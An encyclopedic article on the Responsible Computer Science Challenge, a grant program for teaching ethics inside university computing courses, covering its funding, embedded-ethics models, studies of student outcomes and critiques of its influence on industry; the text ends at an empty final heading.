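# Influence and criticism of the Responsible Computer Science Challenge in AI ethics education

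## What the Challenge funded and how far it spread

The Responsible Computer Science Challenge is a grant program that pays universities to teach ethics inside their computing courses. Four American funders launched it in October 2018: Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser; Omidyar Network, the philanthropic investment firm of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam; Schmidt Futures, founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt; and Craig Newmark Philanthropies, the foundation of craigslist's founder. Mozilla renamed the program the Responsible Computing Challenge in 2023. By 2026 the Challenge had chosen 66 university projects in the United States, Kenya, India and South Africa.

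The funders objected to how computer science departments treated ethics. Their launch statement, Mozilla's *Announcing a Competition for Ethics in Computer Science*, pointed to software that influences which news people read and who gets parole, insurance or a home loan. Paula Goldman of Omidyar Network argued that optional ethics teaching gives students the false impression that ethical thinking is "an ancillary exploration or an afterthought". Kathy Pham, the computer scientist who co-led the program, hoped for a new wave of engineers in the short term and "a culture change in Silicon Valley and beyond" in the long term. A later program description, Mozilla Foundation's *Responsible Computing Challenge*, uses the phrase "industry-wide culture shift". The reasoning is that the courses will influence students, who will then influence the firms that hire them and the products those firms make.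 Grants to universities directly affect only the courses, and critics doubt that the effect extends through students to firms and products.

### Embedded ethics and the stand-alone course

Embedded ethics is the teaching of ethics inside technical computing courses, at the point where the technical material raises ethical questions. It is usually taught as a module of one or two class sessions, normally with an assignment, in a course on a subject such as databases or machine learning. A stand-alone course instead covers computing ethics for a semester, separately from the technical courses.

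The stand-alone course is the older arrangement and is still common. *Multiple Approaches for Teaching Responsible Computing* (Doore, Trim and colleagues, 2025) cites a check of the catalogs of 500 American bachelor's programs in computer science. Of these, 45 percent required an ethics course within the department, and another 7 percent required a technology ethics course in the philosophy department. In a full semester, a class can spend weeks on how a dataset was collected, whether the people in it consented, and who should audit the system built on it. But if students meet ethics only once, late in the degree, and their other teachers never bring it up, many conclude that it has little to do with computer science.

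Harvard faculty had noticed something similar in their own electives. *Embedded EthiCS* (Grosz, Grant and colleagues, 2018) describes students who cared about ethics but lost sight of it as soon as they had a technical design task. The faculty conceded that no single module would make anyone an ethical designer, but they expected repeated modules across many courses to build a habit.

Doore and colleagues advise departments to run both formats, but the Challenge has favored integrating ethics into the curriculum. Its first call asked for changes to existing courses. The 2026 call, Mozilla Foundation's *Responsible Computing Challenge funding opportunity*, excludes any proposal for a stand-alone ethics course "without curricular integration". That wording still allows a new course with ties to the rest of the curriculum, and earlier grantees created some, such as Buffalo's Machine Learning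 and Society.

Embedding ethics in a course can also involve only small changes. In the approach that takes the least effort among those Doore and colleagues describe, an instructor gives an ordinary homework problem a social setting, and students build the same data structure as before. In the most extensive, a theme such as access to high-speed internet runs through the assignments and lectures of a whole course. Doore and colleagues warn from their own teaching that students skip the ethics when they hand in only code and the grader checks only whether it is fast or correct. They recommend also asking for a short written reflection on the design.

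### Who teaches it

Harvard's program, Embedded EthiCS, began in the spring of 2017. Each participating course gets a philosophy teaching assistant with a strong background in ethics, either an advanced doctoral student or a postdoctoral fellow. The philosopher and the computer science professor look through the course for a technical topic that raises an interesting ethical question, then work out case studies for one or two class sessions. The philosopher prepares and leads those sessions and writes an assignment and a way to assess it. Depending on the size of the class, the philosopher, the regular teaching assistants or the students themselves grade the assignment.

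In the module for Harvard's introductory machine learning course, a philosopher began with theories of wrongful discrimination, then presented an employer whose hiring procedure had a sound business rationale but produced results that correlated with race. Students asked whether this was discrimination on an anti-classification theory, which objects to sorting people by race at all, and on an anti-subordination theory, which objects to practices that keep a disadvantaged group down. They then applied the distinction to mathematical definitions of fairness, to a proof that several plausible definitions cannot in general all hold at once, and to COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime. For the assignment, they had to design a hiring algorithm that reduced the disparity and defend their choices.

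Such a module takes about three hours of the professor's time, according to the later journal version of the Harvard paper, also titled *Embedded EthiCS*. That includes helping to design the module, attending the session and mentioning the topic at other points in the course. The philosopher spends much more time, 14 to 20 hours a week for three or four modules a term. A department that wants to copy Harvard therefore needs trained philosophers and money to pay them, and many colleges have no doctoral program in philosophy to draw on.

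Stanford fills the role with postdoctoral fellows instead. Its program started in fall 2020 as a partnership between the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, the Institute for Human-Centered AI and the computer science department, according to the center's *Embedded Ethics*. The fellows are based at the center and work with computer science faculty and graduate students on lectures, homework and assessments for the core undergraduate courses.

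At Northeastern, the philosophy department, the Khoury College of Computer Science and the Ethics Institute started the teaching together, which led to two permanent hires to keep delivering the modules. At Brown, a specialized program for undergraduate teaching assistants supported ethics content in 15 computer science courses.

These choices affect how long the teaching lasts. Postdoctoral fellows leave after a few years and undergraduate assistants graduate, so Stanford and Brown have to keep recruiting and training replacements. Northeastern's permanent staff can improve the same module year after year, but the university has to fund their salaries. Harvard has looked for a way to rely less on its philosophers. By 2022 it was testing what it calls co-piloting, in which the computer science instructor leads a well-developed module and a postdoctoral fellow assists.

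### Cohorts, sums and funders

The first competition had two stages. Teams could win up to $150,000 to develop and pilot an idea, and the most promising could then win up to $200,000 more to spread it. In 2019 a panel of 19 judges picked 17 first-stage winners in 13 states, as Mozilla announced in *$2.4 Million in Prizes for Schools Teaching Ethics Alongside Computer Science*. Omidyar Network gave the prize total as $2.47 million. The smallest winning department taught 87 students and the largest 3,650.

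Their plans varied. Georgia Tech proposed role-playing games about new technologies, and later built one around self-driving buses. Columbia planned an "ethical companion" to the ordinary textbook. The University of Maryland, Baltimore County, wanted "red teams" to look for harm that students' projects might do. Bemidji State, in Minnesota, offered workshops for faculty at other institutions. Including its second stage, the first competition paid out $3.5 million between December 2018 and April 2021, according to Northeastern University's *Responsible Computer Science Challenge*.

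In August 2022 Mozilla announced an expansion to Kenya and India with help from USAID, the US foreign aid agency. The Challenge took its new name in 2023 and began a second American round that year. Mozilla Foundation (2023) announced 15 awards totaling $2,225,000, an average of just under $150,000 each. Adelphi University's *Adelphi Professors Join Mozilla Foundation Cohort to Redesign Responsible Computing Courses* reports that the university's $150,000 was for redesigning two courses. Eight South African universities joined in 2025.

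For 2026 Mozilla expected to make ten American awards of up to $125,000 each over two years, but its wiki lists nine awardees: Colorado School of Mines, Denver, George Washington, Maryland Baltimore County, New York University, New Mexico, North Carolina at Charlotte, Spelman College and Texas at Austin.

| Cohort | Projects | Money |
|---|---|---|
| United States, first | 17 | $3.5 million over two stages |
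| Kenya, 2023 | 8 | up to $1.2 million, shared with India |
| India, 2023 | 9 | see Kenya |
| United States, 2023 | 15 | $2,225,000 |
| South Africa, 2025 | 8 | no sum listed |
| United States, 2026 | 9 | up to $125,000 each |

By 2022 the Mellon Foundation, the Rockefeller Brothers Fund and USAID had joined the original four funders. Mozilla now marks only Mellon as a current funder, and the 2026 call names only Mellon and Mozilla.

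The subject matter has also changed. In 2019 Pham talked about putting ethics into courses on algorithms, compilers and computer architecture. The 2023 awards included projects on spatial justice, digital disability cultures and African approaches to technology design. One suggestion in the 2026 call is to connect Indigenous knowledge with version control, the practice of tracking changes to code. This emphasis fits Mellon, which is best known for supporting the humanities. A student in a 2026 project may therefore get something rather different from the short applied-philosophy module that Harvard designed.

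### What the counts show, and what lasted

By Mozilla's own count, the Challenge has reached 64,211 students and 882 faculty and staff. The United States accounts for 58,274 of the students, Kenya for 2,847, India for 1,843 and South Africa for 1,247. These totals don't yet include anyone from the 2026 cohort, which has only just started.

These figures count people reached, so they cannot show what anyone learned or how many students would have covered the same material without a grant. Mozilla does not define "student" in these counts. Someone who attended one session on privacy may count the same as someone who took a redesigned course for a whole semester, and someone who took three altered courses may be counted three times.

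A few very large lecture courses also account for much of the totals. In its 2022 review of the first American cohort, Mozilla Foundation reported more than 15,000 students overall but credited Berkeley alone with about 20,000, at roughly 7,000 a year in three of its largest classes. Both figures can be true only if the overall total was well above 15,000. Mozilla's current table lists 26,385 students for that cohort. If that total counts Berkeley's 20,000 on the same basis, Berkeley accounts for about three quarters of it. Santa Clara reached about 600 students directly, and Colby and Bowdoin together reached 464.

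Better evidence comes from what universities kept after the grants ended. Northeastern's two permanent hires are the clearest case, since a university is unlikely to commit to salaries for a project it considers finished. Its team also won internal funding to take the modules to partner campuses in Britain and California. Haverford rebuilt its data structures and algorithms curriculum and added a new required course. Colby made its computing ethics course one of two required courses in a new AI concentration. These examples all come from the funder's own review, which describes the position in 2022, and the funder had good reason to emphasize successes. Still, new posts and degree requirements are public, so a university could easily contradict a false claim about them.

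Repeat awards are weaker evidence because they mainly show that Mozilla was satisfied. Northeastern, Buffalo and Berkeley won in both the first and second American rounds, and Maryland Baltimore County won again in 2026 under a different lead. The second grants did fund new work. Northeastern's paid for a summer workshop to train faculty from other institutions, and Berkeley's linked curriculum development to training teaching assistants across its data science courses. Mozilla has also made follow-on grants. Prairie View A&M University's *Bridging Technology Ethics and Rural Justice* (2025) reports nearly $50,000 for the second phase of a project from the 2023 cohort.

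### How much credit the Challenge can take

Embedded ethics spread widely after 2018, but it predates the Challenge. Harvard piloted it in 14 courses between spring 2017 and spring 2018, and received its 2019 Challenge award to expand the program's open-access resources. The grant may well have helped Harvard share its materials sooner and more widely.

The evidence that the Challenge influenced Stanford is even weaker. Mozilla's 2022 review lists Stanford, with Toronto, Tufts and the Technion in Israel, among the places that had "adopted or studied" Harvard's model, which could mean anything from running a full program to making a few inquiries. Any influence would have come through Harvard. Stanford appears in none of the Challenge's lists of curriculum awardees, and its one entry on Mozilla's wiki is a student project on private use of AI chat systems. Mozilla Foundation's *Responsible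 Computing Challenge Playbook*, a free guide for instructors that grantees helped to write, lists contributors from 18 universities and colleges, but none from Stanford. The only direct link in the early records is that the Stanford ethics professor Joshua Cohen was one of the judges of the first competition.

The case for crediting the Challenge is much stronger at Northeastern. *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (2022), a study that Challenge money also made possible, dates the university's modules to 2019 and says that the Challenge supported them at first. The university took over afterwards. Some grantees carried their work to other institutions. Haverford's changes extended to related courses at nearby Bryn Mawr, and the Colby and Bowdoin team developed a course for Pan-Atlantic University in Nigeria. In an account of its 2023 grantee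 meeting, which Harvard's team hosted, Mozilla Foundation lists helping to draft the White House's AI Bill of Rights among awardees' achievements. Two grantees did take White House science policy jobs in 2021, but a curriculum grant is unlikely to be the reason they were appointed.

A larger achievement for the Challenge would be influence on CS2023, the curriculum guidelines that ACM, the IEEE Computer Society and AAAI issue about once a decade. Ethics has a much bigger place in them than in the 2013 edition. SIGCSE's *Strategies for Operationalizing the CS2023 Society-Ethics-Profession Recommendations* (2024) explains that the guidelines divide the degree into 17 knowledge areas. One covers society, ethics and the profession, and each of the other 16 now contains an ethics unit, so every department that follows the guidelines has, at least on paper, embedded ethics across its degree.

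CS2023 has a documented but limited connection to the Challenge. Doore and colleagues wrote their paper on teaching responsible computing as part of the CS2023 effort. An early listing on the project's site (Doore, Blumenthal and colleagues, in *Ethics in CS Education*) gives one of the six authors, Joycelyn Streator, a Mozilla Foundation affiliation. Stacy Doore and Atri Rudra had worked on Challenge grants, and Rudra co-edited the playbook with Pham. Bobby Schnabel had been a Challenge judge. The finished paper refers instructors to nine sections of the playbook, including ones on difficult conversations in class and what to tell students about choosing an employer. People who had helped make the playbook thus brought it into the advice that accompanies CS2023.

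The ACM's list of people who drafted the CS2023 ethics knowledge area includes two of the paper's authors, Richard Blumenthal and Michelle Trim, but no one with a Mozilla affiliation. It also lists Mehran Sahami, who co-leads Stanford's program, as a contributor, and the committee publicized its draft at an embedded ethics conference at Stanford in March 2023. On this evidence, Stanford's claim to have influenced the text is at least as strong as the Challenge's, but both claims are weak because committee membership does not show who argued for what. The expansion also has gaps. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) criticizes CS2023 for offering no specific guidance for courses on the theory of computation and calls for some in the next revision.

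Another explanation is that the grants and the guidelines had a common cause. In a review of research on computing ethics teaching, N. Brown and colleagues attribute the growing support for it partly to the "techlash", the public discontent with technology companies over privacy, monopoly and business strategy. They see the larger ethics section in CS2023 as reflecting the same trend. The Challenge's launch statement also drew on that discontent. Harvard's modules grew out of student demand for two electives, before the Challenge offered any money. Many departments would probably have moved toward teaching ethics anyway, and the Challenge most plausibly changed the outcome at places like Northeastern, where its grant paid for the first modules.

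## What studies of students have measured

Northeastern's Challenge grant also helped pay for a study of whether its modules worked, *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education*. Matthew Kopec and colleagues surveyed students in five courses before and after a module. They preregistered the study, filing their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance so that they could not pick the most favorable result afterwards. The study had no control group. Of its 431 students, 189 (44 percent) gave usable answers to both surveys.

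### Attitudes before and after a module

*Philosophers and Embedded Ethics* (Basl, Creel and colleagues, 2025), by members of the Northeastern and Harvard teams, describes a typical Northeastern module for an upper-level course on data mining and machine learning. Students compare philosophical accounts of fairness and the tradeoffs each involves. They then find similar tradeoffs in fairness metrics, the formulas programmers use to check whether a model treats groups of people alike. Students who follow the lesson should see that choosing a formula also means choosing between values.

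Kopec and colleagues asked about something close to that belief. After the modules, agreement that design is value-laden, meaning that technical choices carry value judgments, rose by 0.34 points. Agreement with a check question, which the teaching should not have affected, rose by 0.08 points. People often answer a little differently the second time they see a survey, and without a control group the check question is the only guide to how much. Subtracting that 0.08 leaves a gain of 0.26 points for the belief about design and no gain for the belief that moral implications matter, which also rose by 0.08 points.

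This correction is rough because the questions may not all drift by the same amount. Even so, the belief about design, which the modules teach most directly, moved about four times as far as the check question. The result for moral implications is harder to interpret because students already agreed strongly before the teaching began. On a seven-point scale, a class that starts at an average of 6.5 can gain at most half a point, and a student who has already chosen the top answer cannot show any gain. The modules may have deepened that student's view without changing the score. There may also have been little to change, because few students needed persuading that morality matters.

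Students also reported that the modules had left them better prepared for the ethical side of their work. These reports can help a department judge whether its students will accept the teaching. They are weaker evidence of learning, because a student who enjoyed a class may well say that it helped, and nobody tested the students' preparation with a task.

Harvard's first evaluation asked only for this kind of opinion. In the pilot, 85 percent of students agreed that the ethics session had increased their interest in the moral issues it covered, according to *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026). But in a later student magazine article, *What's Going On With Embedded EthiCS?*, Lattman reported that few Harvard students take the program seriously and that many find it "funny-bad". A magazine article is weaker evidence than a survey, but the pilot survey has weaknesses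 too, because the program was evaluating itself in its first year or so, when the sessions were a novelty.

More recent before-and-after surveys have the same weakness as Northeastern's. Virginia Tech put ethics assignments into three courses in spring 2024, and *Embedded Ethics in CS* reports higher confidence at the end of the two that covered data structures. *Ethics Training Agents* (2026) reports the largest gains, from 15 small groups that discussed the ethics of technology designs alongside role-playing AI agents. Participants' scores rose by 1.43 standard deviations for awareness of ethical issues and by 1.28 for reasoning about consequences. Effects that large are rare in education research. Participants answered the same scales before and after the activity, so some of the rise probably reflects what they had just been discussing.

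### Confidence, and whether more modules add to it

A module might change students' attitudes, self-efficacy, moral reasoning or ability to notice ethical problems, and a study that measures one of these gives little evidence about the other three. For example, a programmer building a model to approve loans may believe that ethics matters (attitude), feel able to raise a problem with her manager (self-efficacy) and argue well about a written dilemma on fairness (moral reasoning), yet still fail to notice that the postal codes in her data stand in for race.

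The University of Toronto has the best evidence on students' confidence, mainly because its first study had a comparison group. In winter 2021, Diane Horton and colleagues added two modules on COVID-19 contact tracing to a second programming course for computer science majors. The topic suited a course on algorithms and set privacy against public health. Each student argued for an assigned stakeholder, such as a health professional or someone who put privacy first, so nobody had to defend a personal opinion in front of the class. A short writing exercise counted for 1 percent of the grade. The comparison group was students in a different second programming course, who answered the same survey but got no ethics modules.

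The survey had six questions about interest in ethical issues and confidence in dealing with them, for a maximum score of 42. *Notes on* *"Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses: Does it Work?"*, an online summary of the Toronto paper, gives the averages:

| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course with modules (217 students) | 28.14 | 32.39 | +4.25 |
| Course without modules (624 students) | 27.87 | 28.21 | +0.34 |

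The two groups started with about the same scores, and the scores of students without modules barely changed. Scores in the module course rose 3.91 points more than in the other course, or about 0.65 of a point more on each seven-point question. The effect is about 0.6 standard deviations, so the average student in the module course finished ahead of roughly seven in ten students in the other. That is a sizable effect for two class sessions, and repeat testing cannot explain it because both groups took the survey twice.

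The results could have other explanations. The researchers did not assign students at random, and the groups differed. Women made up 38 percent of the comparison group and 24 percent of the module group, while first-generation students made up 15 percent and 6 percent, respectively. The groups had equal starting scores, which reduces this concern but doesn't show that they would have changed in the same way without the modules. The second module came in week 12, close to the final survey, and students who have just had a class on ethics know which answers their instructors want.

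In a 2023 follow-up study, Horton's team looked at students who had modules in several courses. According to Abdalla and colleagues, the team again found a gain after the first module, but students with several modules in one semester reported no more confidence than students with one. Scores fell between semesters, and a new module brought them back to the earlier level. The Toronto researchers conclude, in the abstract reprinted in the Embedded Ethics Education Initiative's *Publications and Presentations*, that "a modest number of periodic exposures" over a degree may be enough.

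A department with a tight budget could therefore run one module a term and get the same survey scores. The founders of Harvard's embedded ethics program expected repeated modules to build a habit that grows stronger with practice. Toronto's scores instead look like an effect that fades and has to be renewed. But the survey may be unable to record further growth, since a student can learn a good deal about privacy in one module and about bias in the next while feeling equally confident after both.

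It is also unclear whether courses should aim to raise students' confidence. In *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index*, Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 464 American computing students and professionals. Those who had completed an ethics or professionalism course were more confident that they could handle ethical issues and more likely to think that workplaces respond when someone raises one. They were also somewhat more likely to endorse techno-solutionism, the belief that technology alone can solve any problem. A good ethics course should teach students to reject one of the statements on the survey's techno-solutionism scale, that large enough datasets can overcome any bias in how people collected them.

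The survey was taken at one point in time, so it cannot show that the courses caused either difference. It also asked only about completed courses, so it may have missed students who were taught ethics in modules. Across the whole sample, techno-solutionism and faith in workplaces had a correlation of 0.44, so some of what these surveys record as ethical confidence may be optimism. However, people who scored higher on the two confidence scales were more likely to report having acted on an ethical concern at work. Padiyath and colleagues point out that acting may have built the confidence.

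### Moral reasoning

Long before the Challenge existed, a controlled comparison at Georgia Tech had a much less encouraging result. *Engineering Ethical Curricula* (Drake, Griffin and colleagues, 2005) compared a semester-long ethics course, an industrial engineering course with an ethics module, and a class with no ethics teaching. The module was about as long as many modules today, with two lectures, two short cases worked through in class, and a third case as a group lab assignment.

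All three groups took the second version of the Defining Issues Test before and after. Test takers read moral dilemmas and choose which considerations matter most in deciding them. The test draws on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that people's moral reasoning progresses from self-interest to rules and social expectations, and then to general principles. The main score, from 0 to 95, is the percentage of a person's reasoning that is based on general principles.

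The researchers' summary of *Engineering Ethical Curricula* reports that students in the full course improved by less than 0.2 standard deviations, while students who had the module did slightly worse when they retook the test. Neither group improved more than the control class, and the researchers attributed any improvement mainly to familiarity with the test. If they had surveyed only the full course, its instructors could easily have credited the small gain to their teaching.

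However, the control class had only 26 students, compared with 129 in the full course and 109 with the module. With groups of that size, a study can reliably detect only effects of about 0.6 standard deviations or more. Toronto found roughly that effect for confidence, but it would be a large effect for two lectures to have on a test of general moral reasoning. The comparison could have missed a modest benefit from the full course. It is less likely to have missed one from the module, whose result was slightly in the wrong direction.

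The choice of test also matters. Drake and colleagues acknowledged that their test measures only moral judgment, not the ability to recognize when a situation calls for it, and that a general test may miss the judgment a particular profession needs. Several of them later helped develop a replacement based on technical dilemmas, which Borenstein, Drake and colleagues also tried with a control group in *The Engineering and Science Issues Test (ESIT)* (2010).

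The journal version, *Engineering ethical curricula* (2005), recommends teaching ethics at several points in the curriculum and tying it to the students' own discipline. This closely resembles embedded ethics and predates Harvard's program by more than a decade. The experiment gave the recommendation no direct support, because none of the three groups had been taught that way. Toronto's 2023 study came closer to testing repetition, but it measured confidence and interest, so whether repeated modules improve moral reasoning is still unknown.

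### Noticing a problem that nobody has pointed out

Ethical problems in software are seldom labeled, so noticing them may be the most practical skill a course could teach. This skill is hard to measure with a survey, because asking students whether a situation raises ethical issues already suggests to them that it might.

Foster-Hanson, Oktar and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Measurement of Technology Ethics Education using the REGAIN Empirical Framework*, tried to avoid this problem in a study of Princeton undergraduates. REGAIN stands for the six things they measure: how students reason, how they evaluate their own reasoning, which goals they put first, how aware they are of moral issues, what information they would seek, and what they take to be the norms among developers. Each student imagined developing four products, such as facial recognition software. Only the last two descriptions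 stated an ethical concern. Before students saw any question that mentioned ethics, they wrote down which factors they would consider.

The study compared 67 students from a semester-long elective on technology ethics with 315 other undergraduates of similar majors and backgrounds. The elective covered six ethical theories and cases of social harm, and had students role-play development teams that must decide with little information. On seven-point scales, its students differed from the others in several ways:

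| Measure | Ethics course | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of moral issues | 5.77 | 5.20 |
| Reliance on deliberation | 5.82 | 5.43 |
| Reliance on intuition | 3.54 | 4.05 |
| Predictability of consequences | 3.49 | 4.10 |
| Weight given to society's goals | 5.72 | 5.36 |
| Weight given to the organization's goals | 4.74 | 5.13 |

The ethics students were also more willing to consult experts and people with different perspectives, and they had a lower opinion of working developers, whom they expected to put their own careers first. They were no more confident than the comparison group about making the decisions. Students who have just learned how hard it is to predict a product's effects have good reason not to feel more confident, though at Toronto this result might have looked like a failure.

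The evidence is mixed on whether ethics students notice moral problems that are not pointed out to them. Foster-Hanson and colleagues report no significant difference in moral awareness between the groups for scenarios that left the ethics out. They suggest that the sample was too small, or that one course is not enough for students with little work experience. However, in the analysis they report, they tested whether the gap between the groups depended on the type of scenario and found no sign that it did. This is consistent with ethics students noticing somewhat more in both types. The ethics students also used words such as "fairness" and "bias" more often in their written answers, whether or not the scenario had raised a concern. This is the study's most promising result, though students who have just taken an ethics course may use those words without seeing any specific harm.

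A more basic problem with the comparison is that students chose the elective, and about half of the 132 enrolled then chose to take the survey, for a $20 gift card. People who care about ethics were probably more likely to do both. The researchers had planned to survey everyone at the start of the semester too, but only 33 ethics students completed both rounds, so the main results use the final survey alone. At the start, those 33 did not differ significantly from the comparison group, except in being less open-minded, but a sample that small could miss a fair-sized difference. Google, which has an interest in how universities train its future engineers, paid for the research. The team preregistered its main comparison and published its data and code, so outsiders can check the analysis. Because the study examined a semester-long elective, it does not test the effect of a two-session module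 in a required course.

Random assignment would address self-selection. *Ethics vs. Abstraction* (2024) describes a laboratory experiment in which 85 students learned k-means clustering, a method for sorting data into groups, through either a story containing an ethical problem or abstract numerical examples. Students took tests before and after the lesson on both the technical material and spotting ethical issues. The design also addresses a common worry among instructors that ethics distracts from the computer science. However, the experiment covers only one lesson and cannot show whether students would spot a problem months later.

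### What a module is supposed to teach

Many modules do not state clearly what students should be able to do afterwards, which makes it harder to choose an outcome to measure. A disappointing result can then always be blamed on the measure. Basl and colleagues, who run such programs, describe the shared aim very broadly, as making students more critically reflective about the design, use and governance of computing. They acknowledge that choosing goals to suit a given course takes careful thought, and they defer the question of evaluation.

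Students at Northeastern usually take an introductory course on technology ethics before the modules, which all draw on the same framework of skills. Harvard has no required core course and lets its modules vary, which makes it easier to fit the ethics to the technical topic but harder to find one test that would be fair to every module.

Written goals are not enough either. Toronto set four: to connect the ethics closely to the course, to make students feel safe sharing opinions, to make the modules enjoyable, and to create enthusiasm for learning more. Students rated the modules highly on these goals, with an average of 20.2 out of 25. But all four concern students' experience of the class, so a class could meet them without making students any better at finding the flaw in a contact-tracing app. Georgia Tech, by contrast, used a demanding test, but it measured a general ability that a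 few hours of engineering cases may have been unlikely to improve.

Graded assignments may already provide the better measure. Harvard's machine learning students had to design a hiring algorithm and defend it. Graders could score such work from students who had taken a module and students who had not, without knowing which were which, and do so again in a later course. Researchers have rarely followed students that far, although a 2024 Toronto survey did include some who were on work placements. Nobody has yet tested whether what students learn about ethics in theory of computation courses carries over to later technical courses, according to *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses*.

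Ethics teaching has grown faster than the evidence about its effects. Harvard now typically runs modules in 24 courses a year, and Kopec, who has since become the program's director, told the Harvard Gazette's *Technically, it's possible. Ethically, it's complicated* (2025) that professors ask for more than the program can supply. The teaching also takes more varied forms. In CS50, Harvard's large introductory course, it consists of short explanations and reflection questions inside the problem sets, which are very different from the discussions that Toronto evaluated. In spring 2024, Embedded EthiCS @ Harvard launched a two-part survey of engineering and computing students to guide its own teaching and that of universities copying it. Harvard does not appear to have published the results, and neither Harvard nor Stanford seems to have published a controlled study of what its students learn.

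## Whether the teaching changes practice in industry

The Challenge's funders want to change the technology industry through the graduates it hires. This requires graduates to notice and raise ethical problems at work, and employers to act on them. At Volkswagen, engineers objected to software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution to legal levels only while a test lasted, but the company used it in its diesel cars anyway. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports that the engineers complained to management but did not go to the authorities. By 2018 the scandal had cost the company about $30 billion, and the extra pollution had caused an estimated 59 early deaths in the United States. The engineers could see that something was wrong without a course, though one might have taught them when to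 go to a regulator.

### The structural critique

According to the structural critique, harm from technology comes mainly from incentives, management and law, so training individual engineers changes little. Deborah Raji was at the Mozilla Foundation, which runs the Challenge, when Raji, Scheuerman and Amironesei (2021) made a version of this critique in *You Can't Sit With Us*. They argued that engineers are often absent from the decisions that lead to harm. Executives, salespeople and marketing staff make many of those decisions, sometimes without telling the engineers what their work is for. After the Quebec Bridge collapsed in 1907, a royal commission blamed its engineers, including Theodore Cooper. A later study of the organizations involved pointed to confusing contracts, which better ethics training for Cooper would not have fixed.

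Raji and her co-authors also object that a quick course in ethics encourages engineers to think they can handle real problems alone, when those problems need lawyers, managers, social scientists and the people a system affects. They call the imagined engineer who can do all of this the "ethical unicorn".

Raji and colleagues surveyed 254 AI ethics courses at 132 universities, although they could read the full syllabus for only 84. No course explicitly discussed the limits of its own discipline, and only five were set up so that students from different majors could easily take them together. The survey covered whole courses, so it gives little direct evidence about modules. The criticism fits Harvard's modules less well because philosophers lead them, though one visit from a philosopher is still far from the joint work that Raji and colleagues want. Their claim that ethics teaching makes no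 noticeable difference to what students later build has weaker support. They cite a 1991 article on education and development and point out that scandals keep happening, but scandals could continue even if the teaching had prevented some.

Ben Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, explains how a company can welcome ethics and still change very little. Companies adopt the parts that protect their reputation or help them grow, and resist the parts that cost money. When Facebook and Twitter announced spending on privacy, security and abuse, their share prices fell quickly. Executives can also keep a controversial project secret and divide it among teams, so few people know what they are building. Engineers who find out and protest often resign or lose their place on the project. Green names the Challenge in his survey of tech ethics programs, but most of his evidence comes from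 companies.

If these critics are right, better-trained engineers will notice more problems but fix hardly any more than before. Evidence from workplaces is relevant to both parts of that prediction.

### Noticing a problem at work

Diane Horton's team at Toronto has come closest to following students out of the classroom, with a 2024 study of students who had gone on to work placements in industry or research. The researchers examined whether ethics modules had led students to learn more about ethics on their own, whether they were better at recognizing ethical issues at work, and whether they thought the modules had helped them deal with those issues. In the abstract, on the Embedded Ethics Education Initiative's publications page, the researchers conclude that modules "can indeed have this kind of positive impact" but call for further assessment.

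The university has since described the result with more confidence. In the University of Toronto's *Initiative trains U of T students to integrate ethical considerations*, Horton says that modules in only one or two courses left students "better able to identify ethical issues arising in their work". A university program page makes the stronger claim that the team's research "confirms" an impact beyond the classroom. The abstract is more reliable, since part of the finding again depends on students' own opinion of whether the modules helped.

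The university's article also describes one student, Malaikah Hussain, who took the contact-tracing module in her first year. She later chose further courses on ethics and computing, and during an internship she organized an event on electronic waste and the life cycle of the company's technology. Hussain noticed an issue and raised it, which is the program's aim. The article does not mention any change in how the company handled its waste, and the university was celebrating a teaching award, so it had reason to pick a good example.

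Some Harvard students doubt that they need help noticing ethical problems. Lattman attended an ethics module in a programming course for an April 2023 article in the Harvard Crimson's magazine, along with about 50 of the course's nearly 200 students. A philosopher spent 20 minutes on the meaning of "responsible" and then discussed cases such as Facebook letting housing advertisers discriminate by race. The assignment was a 400-word essay on what an engineer should do after foreseeing that a design would cause harm. Lattman wrote that the engineer should choose a different design, and thought any decent person would say the same. The lecture had not explained how to foresee the harm, or whether to refuse, protest or quit if a manager insisted on the design.

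Naomi Bashkansky, a computer science student, told Lattman that the right answer is usually obvious before the lecture starts. Alexander Pedersen liked his first module but found the later ones poorly connected to the technical material, and called the program "almost just performative". Other students disagreed. Amy Zhou said the lectures made her think about the world in different ways, and Annabel Lowe valued the link to real applications. Salil Vadhan, a professor whose course included a homework problem on modeling fairness mathematically, thought most of his students welcomed the module.

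A few interviews cannot show how common either view is. But Lattman made a specific and useful complaint that the module taught why an engineer is responsible for harm but not what to do when the boss disagrees. Alison Simmons, the program's co-director, replied that feedback had been extremely positive and that measuring success would take time, because the proof would lie in the work students do "once they are in industry". That is a fair test, and Harvard could now begin to apply it, since students who took the first modules in 2017 have had time to work for several years.

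### Choosing an employer

Embedded EthiCS aims to teach students to ask whether they should create a technology at all. New engineers seldom get to decide that for their company, but they can choose where to apply. Abdalla and colleagues surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. Nearly all came from universities that taught computing ethics in some form. Respondents ranked six factors in choosing a job, placing pay first, with an average rank of 2.31, and ethical concerns last, at 5.01. About two thirds had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

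Many said they could not be selective in a poor job market. Others said that someone else would take the job, or that managers and lawmakers were responsible for what companies do. The researchers also looked for respondents who had applied to companies linked to practices that worried them, and showed them examples. Of these respondents, 55 percent said they were now less likely to apply for jobs there. So the information seemed to affect at least what some of them said they would do.

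The survey had no comparison group of students without ethics teaching, who might have ranked ethics even lower. It also may not have tested anything the students had been taught. When the researchers read syllabi from the six universities with the most respondents, only one presented students as future workers with moral responsibilities. A module on fairness in machine learning can teach that subject well without making students better prepared to judge a job offer.

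Students also underestimated how many of their peers shared their worries. Among final-year students and recent graduates, 22 percent were strongly concerned about working for a company that invades people's privacy, but only 1 percent thought such concern was typical in their field. Someone who expects to object alone has more reason to keep quiet. Class discussion might correct that impression, but nobody seems to have tested this.

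### Deciding under pressure

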